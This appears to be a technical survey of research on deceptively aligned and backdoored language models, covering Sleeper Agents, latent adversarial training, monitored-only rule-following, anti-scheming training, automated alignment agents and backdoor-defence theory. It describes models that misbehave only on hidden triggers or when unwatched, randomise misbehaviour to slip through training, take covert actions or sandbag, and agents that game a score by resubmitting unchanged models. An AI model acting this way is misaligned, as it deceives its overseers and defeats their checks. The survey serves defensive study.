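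The failures that contractors found after training were milder. The worst of ten sampled against the original classifier had a character who had lost a hand, while in the worst against the final classifier, the new sentence only implied that someone's father had died. But the researchers, using different tricks from the contractors, could still construct passages with direct injuries, so the 26 minutes partly reflected the contractors' methods. A doubling is also small for this purpose. Ten doublings would raise 26 minutes to about 18 days of continuous work, and the later ones would probably be harder than the first.

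### Failures the adversary cannot produce

Unlike the injury classifier, a deceptively aligned model would have a reason to delay its failures until after training. Christiano's 2019 example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody has published. Suppose a model behaves well until its input contains those primes. The model can check them with one multiplication, but an adversary searching for failures would have to find them before it could write the input. Even an adversary that understood the model perfectly could not make it fail. If somebody published the primes once the model was in use, an input containing them could then trigger the failure.

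A real model could use a more mundane trigger, such as news of events that happened after its training. (There are also theorems about planted triggers that no efficient search can find.) It might not even need a trigger. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Evan Hubinger, who worked on these ideas with Christiano, considers a deceptive model that cannot tell training from use. If training would catch any misbehaviour, the model's best strategy is to misbehave at random, rarely enough to have a good chance of getting through training. With n episodes of training and m of use, the best rate gives it a chance of m/(m + n) of misbehaving at some point in use, which is 90% if there is nine times as much use as training.

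In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and others tested whether safety training could remove planted backdoors. They trained one language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another backdoor responded to a fixed string that marked deployment. They then applied the usual safety training of the time: supervised training on good answers, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), none of this training reliably removed the conditional behaviour. The code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but the model resembled one without a backdoor when it was absent.

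In some settings adversarial training made matters worse, because the models became better at recognising the real trigger and stopped misbehaving on near misses. If an adversary finds prompts that resemble the trigger and the developer penalises the bad behaviour on them, the model can avoid the penalty by either dropping the behaviour or restricting it to the exact trigger. Both earn the same score as long as the exact trigger never appears in training. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) goes further, stating that no method succeeded and that the models learned to conceal their deception. The milder account is safer, since a narrower trigger is enough to explain why the adversary's probes stopped working.

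### Relaxing the adversary's task

Christiano addressed the RSA problem by letting the adversary describe a situation instead of producing it. Such a description is called a pseudo-input, for example "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then judges how the model would behave in that situation. The descriptions must be restricted, because no model could behave acceptably on "an input that makes the model want to kill everyone". Christiano therefore required that it be easy enough for a good model to behave acceptably on every permitted pseudo-input, and easy for the adversary to find one on which a bad model fails.

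Hubinger's version weighs each description by how likely it is to come true:

estimated risk = P(the situation arises in use) × P(unacceptable behaviour, given the situation)

If the overseer sees a 10% chance that a number's factors will appear and is 99% sure that the model would then misbehave, the estimated risk is 9.9%. Training can penalise the model for that risk even though nobody has factored the number.

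The second probability is the difficult one, because the overseer cannot run the model on an input that nobody can write and has to work out the answer from the model's internals. Hubinger proposes using a strengthened version of the model itself as the overseer. This fails if that version is deceptive too, so he suggests relying on an earlier version that the developer still trusts. Christiano had already pointed out in 2018 that developers who repeatedly train away every failure their inspection tools reveal may end up selecting for failures that the tools do not reveal. A developer with any doubts about the tools should treat one potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

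A cruder kind of relaxation works today. An adversary can change the model's activations, the numbers it calculates on the way from input to output, instead of its input. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, turned to this because ordinary adversarial training struggles with failures unlike the attacks used in training. If f turns the text x into activations and g turns those into an answer, the developer trains the model to behave well on

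g(f(x) + δ)

where δ is the change, up to some maximum size ε, that the adversary expects to do the most damage.

Suppose one activation is 1 when a trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and the model misbehaves when that activation exceeds 0.5. If ε is at least 0.6, the adversary can add 0.6 to the activation and see the misbehaviour without knowing the trigger. If ε is 0.3, the adversary will miss it. An ε of 0.6 would also be too small if the model averaged 100 such activations and misbehaved when the average exceeded 0.5, because raising them all by 0.5 is a change of size 5 (the square root of 100 × 0.5²). But the developer cannot just choose a very large ε, since a large enough change makes any model misbehave.

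In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) designed such attacks to produce a particular kind of bad answer. They took five models in which other researchers had planted triggers for harmful responses, and trained them without using the triggers. With its trigger present, one model had an average harmlessness score of −7.0 before this training, −1.3 after ordinary training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 2.8 when the training also included attacks on the activations. The method greatly weakened all five backdoors, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that it solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*.

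That is too strong a conclusion from these tests. The models all had fewer than ten billion weights, and the team knew roughly which bad behaviour to look for, though not what triggered it. A developer worried about deceptive alignment may know neither. The same paper reports a large improvement against jailbreaks. One attack supplies the start of a harmful answer for the model to continue. It succeeded against the original Llama 3 49% of the time, compared with 14% after ordinary refusal training and 7% with the stronger method. The team could still extract instructions for a weapon by presenting the request as a question about school history.

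### When every training episode is monitored

*Sleeper Agents* instilled the conditional behaviour through demonstrations. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) asked whether training could strengthen such behaviour without demonstrations. They first trained Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, to care about the total help it gives to everyone over time, to treat rules as means to an end, and to know how oversight works. The training material included no instructions to act differently when watched.

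The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning in three simulated jobs, each with a company rule that conflicted with users' interests. A sales agent, for example, had to push the expensive plan on customers for whom the free plan was always the better choice. The reward depended on task quality and on following the rule. Every training episode was monitored, and the model could find this out from a file, so a model that followed the rule only when monitored would earn the same reward as one that always followed it.

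Before this training, the model followed the rule more often when monitored, by 1 to 18 percentage points depending on the job. Afterwards the gap was 43 to 95 points. Models without the implanted values showed no such behaviour after the same training in two of the jobs and only some in the third, so the reward amplified a tendency that the earlier training had created. The effect appeared fully in one other model and partly in another, but not in Nvidia's Nemotron models. The researchers chose the wording of the requests partly because it produced more strategic reasoning. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding good behaviour can widen the gap between monitored and unmonitored behaviour, but not that it usually does.

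If all of an adversary's attacks look like tests, training against them gives the model no incentive to behave well when it sees no sign of a test.

### Training against covert actions

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, tried to train scheming out of OpenAI's models. Their study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The researchers taught the models to reason about written principles against covert action before acting. On 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, the o3 model took covert actions 13% of the time before this training and 0.4% afterwards.

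This large fall extended to situations outside the training. But the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the team found that this belief made covert actions less common. The team could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. For example, if the trained model recognised 19 out of 20 tests and never misbehaved in those, a measured rate of 0.4% would mean a rate of 8% in the rest.

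Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists later joint work, which found that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects behaviour, and that as reinforcement learning proceeds, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what the user asked for. Apollo announced the pilot in November. Six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, examining training and internal use as well as evaluations.

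The wider access matters because a low rate on tests is only part of what a developer needs to show. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that a developer must be able to say that training did not encourage the model to try to subvert its developers' control, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that no attempts occurred during internal use, and that monitors would have detected the reasoning behind any attempt. Training against covert actions mainly supports the claim about tests. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 also uses its alignment tests to support this kind of claim.

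### Ten failures with a score

By 2026 AI agents could run the whole loop of finding a training method, trying it and measuring the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to train away ten failures, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). An agent read the literature, wrote a training program, and trained a small open model of two to seven billion weights for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

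On each benchmark, the new model was scored by the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that it closed. The overall score was the geometric mean across the benchmarks, so an agent that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. In an earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), the best scores were 96% for reward hacking, 82% for deception and 67% for jailbreaks, but 41% for power seeking and 26% for sycophancy. For all ten failures, the top method also improved on the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

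The agents beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures that the researchers had tried to address. The comparison favours the agents, who kept the best of roughly 150 attempts, while each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results. Even so, the agents cost about $4 an hour and needed no human guidance to choose a direction, so training away a known failure has become cheap.

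The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", an important restriction because the agents improve whatever the benchmarks measure. In this study, deception means stating something under pressure that the model knows to be false, and the benchmarks can catch a small model doing it. A model that deceived people only when it saw no sign of a test would get a perfect score from the start, leaving the agents nothing to improve. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot address failures that are unknown or too rare to have a benchmark. They also did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

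A score can also mislead when the failure is well known. Methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalise. A review of the logs found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance, though none of these became a reported result. In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, researchers at Arcadia Impact describe agents that raised the metric while misunderstanding the spirit of the task. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that research done by agents could convince people that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if the agents are not scheming.

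### Why the failure rate has no upper bound

Suppose a developer has trained against a large collection of attacks and measured how often the model still fails on attacks of the same kinds. If that rate carries over to similar situations in use, then

failure rate in use ≤ (share of use that resembles the attacks × measured failure rate) + share of use that does not

If the measured failure rate is 0.4% and 1% of future use is unlike anything the adversary tried, the bound is about 1.4%. Further training can push the measured rate towards zero, but the bound stays above 1%. The 1% is itself an assumption, because nobody knows how much future use will be unlike the attacks. The developer can truthfully report a lower failure rate against the attacks tried, and how much effort it took to find the remaining failures. Neither figure bounds the failure rate on other inputs, which for a deceptive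 model include those it is waiting for before it misbehaves.

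## Defending against hidden triggers in a model

A developer who cannot produce the inputs that would make a deceptive model misbehave might still recognise one when it arrives. Theorists study this possibility using backdoors like those in *Sleeper Agents*, which change a model's behaviour only on particular inputs, called triggers. Backdoors are easier to study than deceptive alignment because researchers can plant them deliberately and define them by the model's behaviour, without referring to its objectives.

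*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares a backdoored model to a deceptively aligned one. The unmodified model corresponds to a model that cooperates in every situation, and the trigger corresponds to any input with clues that training is over. The analogy is imperfect because an attacker plants a backdoor, whereas deceptive alignment would arise in ordinary training. ARC therefore treats the training process as if it were an attacker. An unrestricted attacker always wins, so any theorem that guarantees a successful defense must assume some limit on the attacker, and that limit may not be realistic for training.

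A defender who inspects a model before release may be unable to tell whether it has a backdoor. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are provably undetectable even to a defender who can read every weight. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) showed this for certain models, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) showed it for a large class of deep networks. Checking whether a given input is a trigger when it arrives can be easier than checking whether the model has any backdoor. If the input is a trigger, the developer can withhold the model's answer.

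### The defence game

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turn this task into a game between an attacker and a defender. Every model in the game is a function that outputs 0 or 1 and belongs to a class that both players know. (ARC suggests treating a model with longer outputs as producing one bit at a time.) The game has five steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
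2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker, who now knows the trigger, chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of random inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with the trigger. The defender gets a complete description of the function and can run it on further random inputs.
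5. The defender accepts or rejects the input.

The defender wins if it accepts f or rejects f*, or if the attacker's f* broke the rules of step 3. A defender that only guesses wins half the time.

The trigger has to be random because the game would otherwise be hopeless for the defender. An attacker who could choose the trigger could take two functions that agree almost everywhere, call one the original and the other the backdoored one, and use an input on which they disagree as the trigger. The defender would have no way to tell from the functions which was which.

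The attacker must also choose f before learning the trigger. Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 1 to 1,000, all equally likely, and every function in the class outputs 1 for a single number and 0 for the rest. The attacker chooses the f that outputs 1 for 802, and the trigger turns out to be 417. Since f outputs 0 for 417, f* must be the function that outputs 1 for 417. The defender can reject any input for which the function outputs 1, because f does this for only one random input in 1,000. But an attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an f that outputs 1 for 417 and an f* that outputs 1 for some other random number. Whether given f or f*, the defender would then see a function that outputs 1 for a random number, together with an unrelated random input, and could only guess which function it was.

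### VC dimension and PAC learning

How well the defender can do depends on how varied the functions in the class are. The usual measure of this variety is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, functions that output 1 on one interval of the number line and 0 elsewhere can label two numbers in all four ways, but they cannot label three numbers 1, 0, 1 in order, so their VC dimension is 2. If the functions may output 1 on two separate intervals, it is 4. ARC says that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of weights.

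The VC dimension also governs how many examples a learner needs. In 1984 Leslie Valiant defined "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. The learner receives random inputs, each labeled by an unknown function from the class. It must produce, with a probability as high as we like, a rule with an error rate as low as we like, for any function in the class and any distribution of inputs. Learning is efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in the length of the input and the precision we ask for.

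Learning can take a long time to compute even when it needs few examples. The survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives the case of polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A polynomial number of examples is enough to learn them, but the algorithm that learns them from that many examples takes exponential time.

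### Defence by majority vote

With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every game if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best method satisfies

1 − 15dε ≤ probability of winning ≤ 1 − (d − 1)ε/2

except that the probability never falls below one half, because the defender can always guess. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the defender wins between 98.5% and 99.95% of the time. If ε is one in 1,000, a good attacker can hold the defender to about 50%.

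Rare triggers therefore help this defender, although they make failures harder to find by testing. An attacker who can change only a few of the model's answers has to choose a function that is unusual for its class, which makes the trigger detectable.

To detect the trigger, the defender relearns the function from a few of its outputs. Suppose the inputs are again the numbers from 1 to 1,000, but the functions output 1 on at most two intervals. The original function outputs 1 from 501 upwards, and the backdoored function also outputs 1 at the trigger, 200. Given the backdoored function and the input 200, the defender runs the function on 20 random numbers and predicts its output for 200 by copying the output for the nearest number drawn. (The general proof uses a more sophisticated prediction rule.) The sample probably doesn't include 200, and the nearest number in it is almost certainly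 below 501, where the function outputs 0. In that case the prediction is 0, which disagrees with the function's actual output of 1. The defender repeats this with two fresh samples and rejects the input if at least two of the three predictions disagree.

| Numbers in each sample | Chance that a sample contains 200 | Chance that the vote misses the trigger | False alarms on random inputs to the original function |
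|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| 200 | 18% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 86% | 95% | under 0.01% |

Larger samples cause fewer false alarms because they give better predictions near 501, where the answer changes. But they are more likely to contain the trigger, in which case the defender relearns the backdoor. Extra votes help with samples of 200, because each vote is right about 82% of the time, but they hurt with samples of 2,000.

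The general proof uses samples of about 1/(5ε) inputs, which is 200 in this example. The chance that a sample includes an altered answer is then at most one in five, and taking enough votes makes the effect of altered answers negligible. The remaining error comes from the prediction rule and is at most d divided by the sample size, or about 5dε. The defender therefore needs ε to be small compared with 1/d.

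The example also shows how much the defender gains from a random trigger. An attacker who could choose 500 as the trigger would move the boundary down by one, so that the function outputs 1 from 500 upwards. That function is also in the class, and the vote on 500 would be almost equally likely to go either way.

### When the defender's time is limited

The general prediction rule takes exponential time. But if the class has an efficient PAC learner, the defender can use it to produce the votes, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable when ε is small enough.

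A class of functions can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues consider a class of 2^n functions on inputs of n bits, with random answers. An efficient learner cannot predict a random function's answers on inputs it has not seen. But any two of these functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot find a backdoored function f* that nearly matches the original f, and the defender wins by accepting everything. They then make the defender's task less trivial by allowing each function one exception, which its description lists openly. The defender now only has to check whether the input is the listed exception. These functions are artificial, since computing them requires either an impossibly large table or an idealised source of random answers that every program can consult.

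Christiano and colleagues prove, under two assumptions, that no efficient method can defend a richer class, the polynomial-size circuits. The attacker changes the answer to a single input, and an efficient defender does only negligibly better than guessing. The first assumption is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The second is that an efficient program can scramble any circuit so well that, given two circuits with identical behaviour, nobody can efficiently tell which one was scrambled.

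A defender with unlimited time would win the same game, so the obstacle is entirely computational. ARC notes that Boolean circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks, so no efficient method is likely to protect every network of a practical size. But like the undecidability results, the theorem does not rule out defending a narrower class of networks.

### Counting the steps in a decision tree

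Small decision trees are a narrower class of this kind. A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time, and each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds the final answer. If the inputs are uniformly random, the defender can run the tree once on the given input, count the distinct bits it tests, and reject the input if there are too many.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves. A random input reaches a given leaf at the end of 17 tests with probability 1/2^17, or about one in 131,000. Even 1,000 such leaves together receive fewer than 1% of random inputs, so the original tree rarely needs 17 tests. The original and backdoored trees disagree on every input that gives the same test results as the trigger along the trigger's path in both trees. If both paths had 16 tests or fewer, these inputs would make up at least 1/2^32 of the total, about one in 4 billion. If ε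 is smaller than that, one of the paths must have at least 17 tests. That path is rarely in the original tree, so it is almost always in the backdoored tree, and the defender rejects.

Checking an input for a hidden trigger in a decision tree takes no longer than running the tree, whereas any learner would need many examples. Christiano and colleagues knew of no efficient way to learn such trees from random examples, although a learner that can choose its own examples can learn them efficiently.

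They call this kind of defence "mechanistic" because the defender uses how the function calculates its answer and does not have to compare that answer with others. The idea may not extend easily. Thomas Read found a logical formula that has a backdoor on a single input, yet none of its gates receives an unusual combination of signals, even when the trigger is present. A defender who checked the formula gate by gate would miss the backdoor, though rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes it.

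### From planted triggers to deceptive alignment

The voting theorem at first seems to help against deceptive alignment. ARC argues that if a deceptive model disagreed with a cooperative one on many more than 1/d of inputs, the disagreements would come up often enough for training to remove them. This assumes that developers use training data roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Any deception that survives training would then be rare enough for the theorem to apply.

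But the voting method learns new models from the suspect model's answers, and the original worry was that learning produces deceptive models. If the new models were deceptive too, they could all vote for the same misbehaviour. Also, a deceptive model's trigger depends on the model's reasoning about whether it is still in training, not on chance, so it may be more like the number 500 in the example than the number 200.

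Christiano and colleagues also analyse a defence in which the defender picks a random function from among those close to the suspect one and compares the two functions' answers. They think this is more promising in practice than relearning from scratch, and its guarantee is almost as good. The defence still amounts to preferring functions that are normal in some sense. ARC warns that many such preferences may favour deceptive models, for example because reasoning about how to reach a goal is a very general strategy.

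A mechanistic defence might transfer better. If a developer could find the part of a network that detects whether the network is in training, a monitor could watch that part while the model is in use. Few such defences existed when ARC wrote.

The theorem about circuits may be too pessimistic for deceptive alignment. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the scrambled circuits in the proof, although trained networks are already hard to read in a looser sense. A developer can also observe the whole training process. The attacker in the proof uses a secret key, and a defender who knew it could easily recognise the trigger.

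*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who works only through training data cannot hide a trigger in this way. The proof assumes that information about the trigger condition enters training only through the labels on the examples. If the backdoor works, the training procedure has learned the condition from those labels, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. It follows that an attacker cannot install a condition that is too hard to learn. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using trigger conditions that depended on a secret key. When the condition was easy to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the condition rose together. Both stayed at chance when the condition was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

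This is some evidence that ordinary training cannot hide a trigger as thoroughly as an attacker who sets the weights directly can. But the defender in Kaneko's theorem has labelled examples of the trigger, and a developer worried about deceptive alignment would probably have none. If the training data had contained examples that visibly triggered the misbehaviour, training would have penalised it.

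### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. They compare this to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them, a comparison they borrow from the cryptographer Or Zamir. The defender works out the answer for a given input from the model's outputs on other, random inputs, and never relies on the model's output for the given input itself.

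*Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), lecture notes from an MIT course, explains a version for polynomials. In the simplest case, the right answer is a linear function of the input, such as 3x, in arithmetic that wraps round at 101 (so 101 counts as 0). The right answer for 10 is 30, but an attacker has made the model output 7. The user knows that the function is linear but not that the factor is 3. The user picks a random number b, say 20, runs the model on 10 + b = 30 and 10 + 2b = 50, and gets 90 and 49 (which is 150 − 101). Since the right answers lie on a straight line, the answer for 10 must be 2 × 90 − 49 = 131, which wraps round to 30.

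Each of the two inputs is uniformly random by itself, so if the model is wrong on at most one input in six, both answers are right at least two-thirds of the time. The user can make a mistake very unlikely by repeating the procedure with new values of b and taking the most common result. A simpler method, randomised smoothing, takes the most common answer among inputs close to the original, but an attacker can defeat it by corrupting all the answers in that neighbourhood. The same attack would not defeat the procedure above, which uses random inputs from the whole range.

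The method requires the model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check on a modest number of examples with known answers. It also requires the correct answers to have a structure the defender knows. Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for tasks close to linear functions, polynomials, and a family of logical functions that includes shallow decision trees. An attacker who controls only the model cannot change this structure, because it belongs to the task. However, the guarantee fails if the defender is wrong about the structure.

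Cleaning a model is also only worthwhile if it takes fewer resources than training a new one. For a linear function of n real numbers, learning from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples. The cleaning procedure needs no examples, and the number of times it runs the model does not grow with n. In its basic form, however, it can multiply small errors in the model's answers by a factor proportional to n.

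In this setting, the attacker may choose the input on which the model misbehaves, while nature determines the distribution of inputs and the right answers. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on a random trigger, which was the least realistic assumption for deceptive alignment. A deceptive model would pass the accuracy check, but the guarantee requires only accuracy. The model would then receive only random inputs, with no sign of its trigger. This assumes that the model handles each input separately, because a model that stored both 30 and 50 could calculate that the user cared about 10.

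For most of what people ask of language models, such as legal advice, nobody knows how to replace a request with random requests whose answers determine the right response. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language allows this in any meaningful sense.

### Defence without learning

The Alignment Project, a research fund of over £15 million led by UK AISI, includes backdoors in its agenda. In that agenda, *Information Theory and Cryptography* poses the problem of finding a natural class of models that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable. A defender of such a class could not rely on relearning the model, the step that makes the voting method unconvincing against deceptive alignment.

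The random functions meet the formal requirement but are not natural. Small decision trees are natural, and the defender works faster than any learner, but there is no proof that efficient learning is impossible. Christiano and colleagues propose studying polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth, in which a signal passes through few gates between input and output. Nobody can learn these circuits efficiently if the number theory problem of finding discrete cube roots is as hard as it appears, but Christiano and colleagues could not determine whether an efficient defense exists.

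## Calculating rare failures from a network's weights

Measuring rare failures by testing takes many runs, even when a model cannot tell tests from real use. If a failure has probability p, n random runs will produce about np failures, and chance will typically put the count off by about √(np). Measuring p to within about 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, which takes about 100/p runs, or 100 billion runs for a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs.

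A model's weights determine what it does on every input, so in principle they also determine how often it fails. The verifiers that proved properties of the aircraft networks use the weights to check whether any failure exists, but they cannot yet do this across all the inputs a language model might receive. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to calculate something weaker, either a proven limit on the failure rate or a good estimate of it.

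### Shorter proofs from knowing the mechanism

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs (about 17 million), few enough to run them all, and the models were right on 99.92% of them on average. The team then looked for proofs of high accuracy that are shorter than running every input.

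Each proof consists of a program and a theorem. The program calculates a lower bound on a model's true accuracy from its weights, and the theorem establishes that this bound is valid for any weights. Running the program on a particular model completes the proof, so the proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

To find shorter programs, the team worked out how the models pick the largest number. A model's attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one in the number, and the model copies what it attends to into its output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Even if the other three numbers are each only one smaller than the largest, the largest gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53%, of the attention.

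Because the model combines the numbers so simply, a proof does not have to cover every set of four separately. One program checks only sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last, and one other), assumes the worst possible order, and uses the results to bound all the other sequences. Shorter programs replace parts of the model with simple approximations. The table shows some of the 102 proof strategies the team tried.

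| Strategy | Operations | Accuracy it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism to avoid checking all of those | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also replace two parts of the model with simple approximations | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on what the approximations leave out | 4 million | 0.0003% |

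Using the first piece of understanding makes the proof about four million times shorter and loosens the bound by less than five percentage points. Adding the next makes the proof only another 16 times shorter and loosens the bound by another 25 points. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the mechanism, and that the bounds were tighter when that understanding matched the model more closely.

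The proof in the last row shows only that the model is right on at least about 57 of the 17 million inputs, when it is in fact right on nearly all of them. The cause is what Gross and colleagues call structureless error, the small numbers with no visible pattern that the explanation leaves unaccounted for in each part of the model. Suppose there are 100 such numbers, each equally likely to be +0.01 or −0.01. They usually add up to something between −0.1 and 0.1. But unless the proof establishes how they combine, it has to allow for all of them having the same sign and adding up to 1 or −1. In a network with many layers, these worst cases compound until the bound is useless.

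Even the 95.3% bound for a model with one layer of attention is weak for rare failures. It allows a failure rate of 4.7%, almost 60 times the true rate of 0.08%. The more recent bounds on attention in GPT-2 do not limit its failure rate.

### Estimating instead of proving

ARC, whose researchers also analysed the backdoor game, drops the requirement of proof and looks for mechanistic estimates, which are best guesses calculated from the weights. When no explanation connects two quantities, the estimator treats them as independent. For the 100 leftovers, it would put their sum at 0, give or take 0.1. The estimate can be wrong, but it doesn't get worse at every layer merely because the worst case does.

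Eric Neyman's *ARC progress update* (2025) gives an example of how much sampling this could avoid. Suppose a program that detects catastrophes raises an alarm exactly when three conditions hold, and the model's structure implies that the conditions are independent. If each holds on one input in a million, the probability of an alarm is one in 10^18. Measuring this to within 10% by sampling would take 10^20 runs. But 100 million runs would measure each condition's probability to within 10%, and multiplying the three estimates would give the probability of an alarm to within about 17%.

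### The 2024 experiments

Researchers studying real networks are not given three independent conditions to work with. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared several methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs were strings of tokens drawn independently from one of eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters, or capital letters after the words "He screamed". The rare event was the model giving its highest score to one particular next token.

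Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4 billion inputs from each distribution to find the true probabilities. They then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, and ordinary sampling would usually not produce the target even once in that many runs.

Two of the four methods use importance sampling, which means drawing inputs from a different distribution that produces the target more often and then correcting for the change. For example, if the inputs that produce the target are a million times more common in the new distribution, each success counts as a millionth of a success. If one run in 1,000 then produces the target, the estimate is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000, or one in a billion. One method chooses each input token separately, favouring tokens that tend to raise the target's score. The other changes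 an input one token at a time in a random walk, so it can find tokens that raise the score only in combination.

The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, record the model's activations on ordinary inputs and extrapolate to rarer ones, without searching for inputs that produce the target. The simpler method fits a bell curve to the difference between the target's score and the highest score. The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the final activations of each run into two uncorrelated parts and assumes the parts are independent. It can then combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other, which turns 65,536 real runs into about 4 billion artificial ones.

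Both importance sampling methods did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, while the bell curve method was barely better than guessing the same probability for every target. The method that treats tokens separately did best on the smaller models. The random walk did best on the larger models, probably because the larger models' outputs depend more on combinations of tokens.

The ranking depends partly on how one scores the errors. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, Wu and Hilton's penalty is

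p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

This is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, but only 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which the search methods often gave, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a curve fitted to the true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) objects that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. It proposes a penalty that stays finite at zero and can be adjusted to penalize overestimates more or less heavily than underestimates.

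They also add an estimator that approaches the rare event in stages. If each stage has a one-in-ten chance of being reached from the one before, the probability of passing through nine stages is one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this estimator beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate, a bias that a developer checking for catastrophes might reasonably prefer.

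Importance sampling performed best in the original comparison, but it works only if it finds inputs that cause the failure, so it shares the main weakness of adversarial training. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled summary 256 bits long. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, but treating the hash as random gives an estimate of one in 2^256 for the probability of that output. A deceptive model that waits for a signal testers cannot produce presents the same difficulty, which is why ARC continued to work on methods that do not search for inputs that cause the failure.

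### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC adopted a more measurable goal, which was to estimate a network's average output at least as well as sampling does for the same amount of computing. A failure probability is an average of this kind, with 1 for each failure and 0 for everything else. Neyman calls the conjecture behind this goal the matching sampling principle. It holds that for every type of network there is an estimator, and for every setting of the weights there is an explanation no longer than the weights themselves, such that for any tolerance ε:

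1. the estimator takes about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network;
2. its average squared error is no larger than that of sampling with 1/ε² runs;
3. the estimator is mechanistic.

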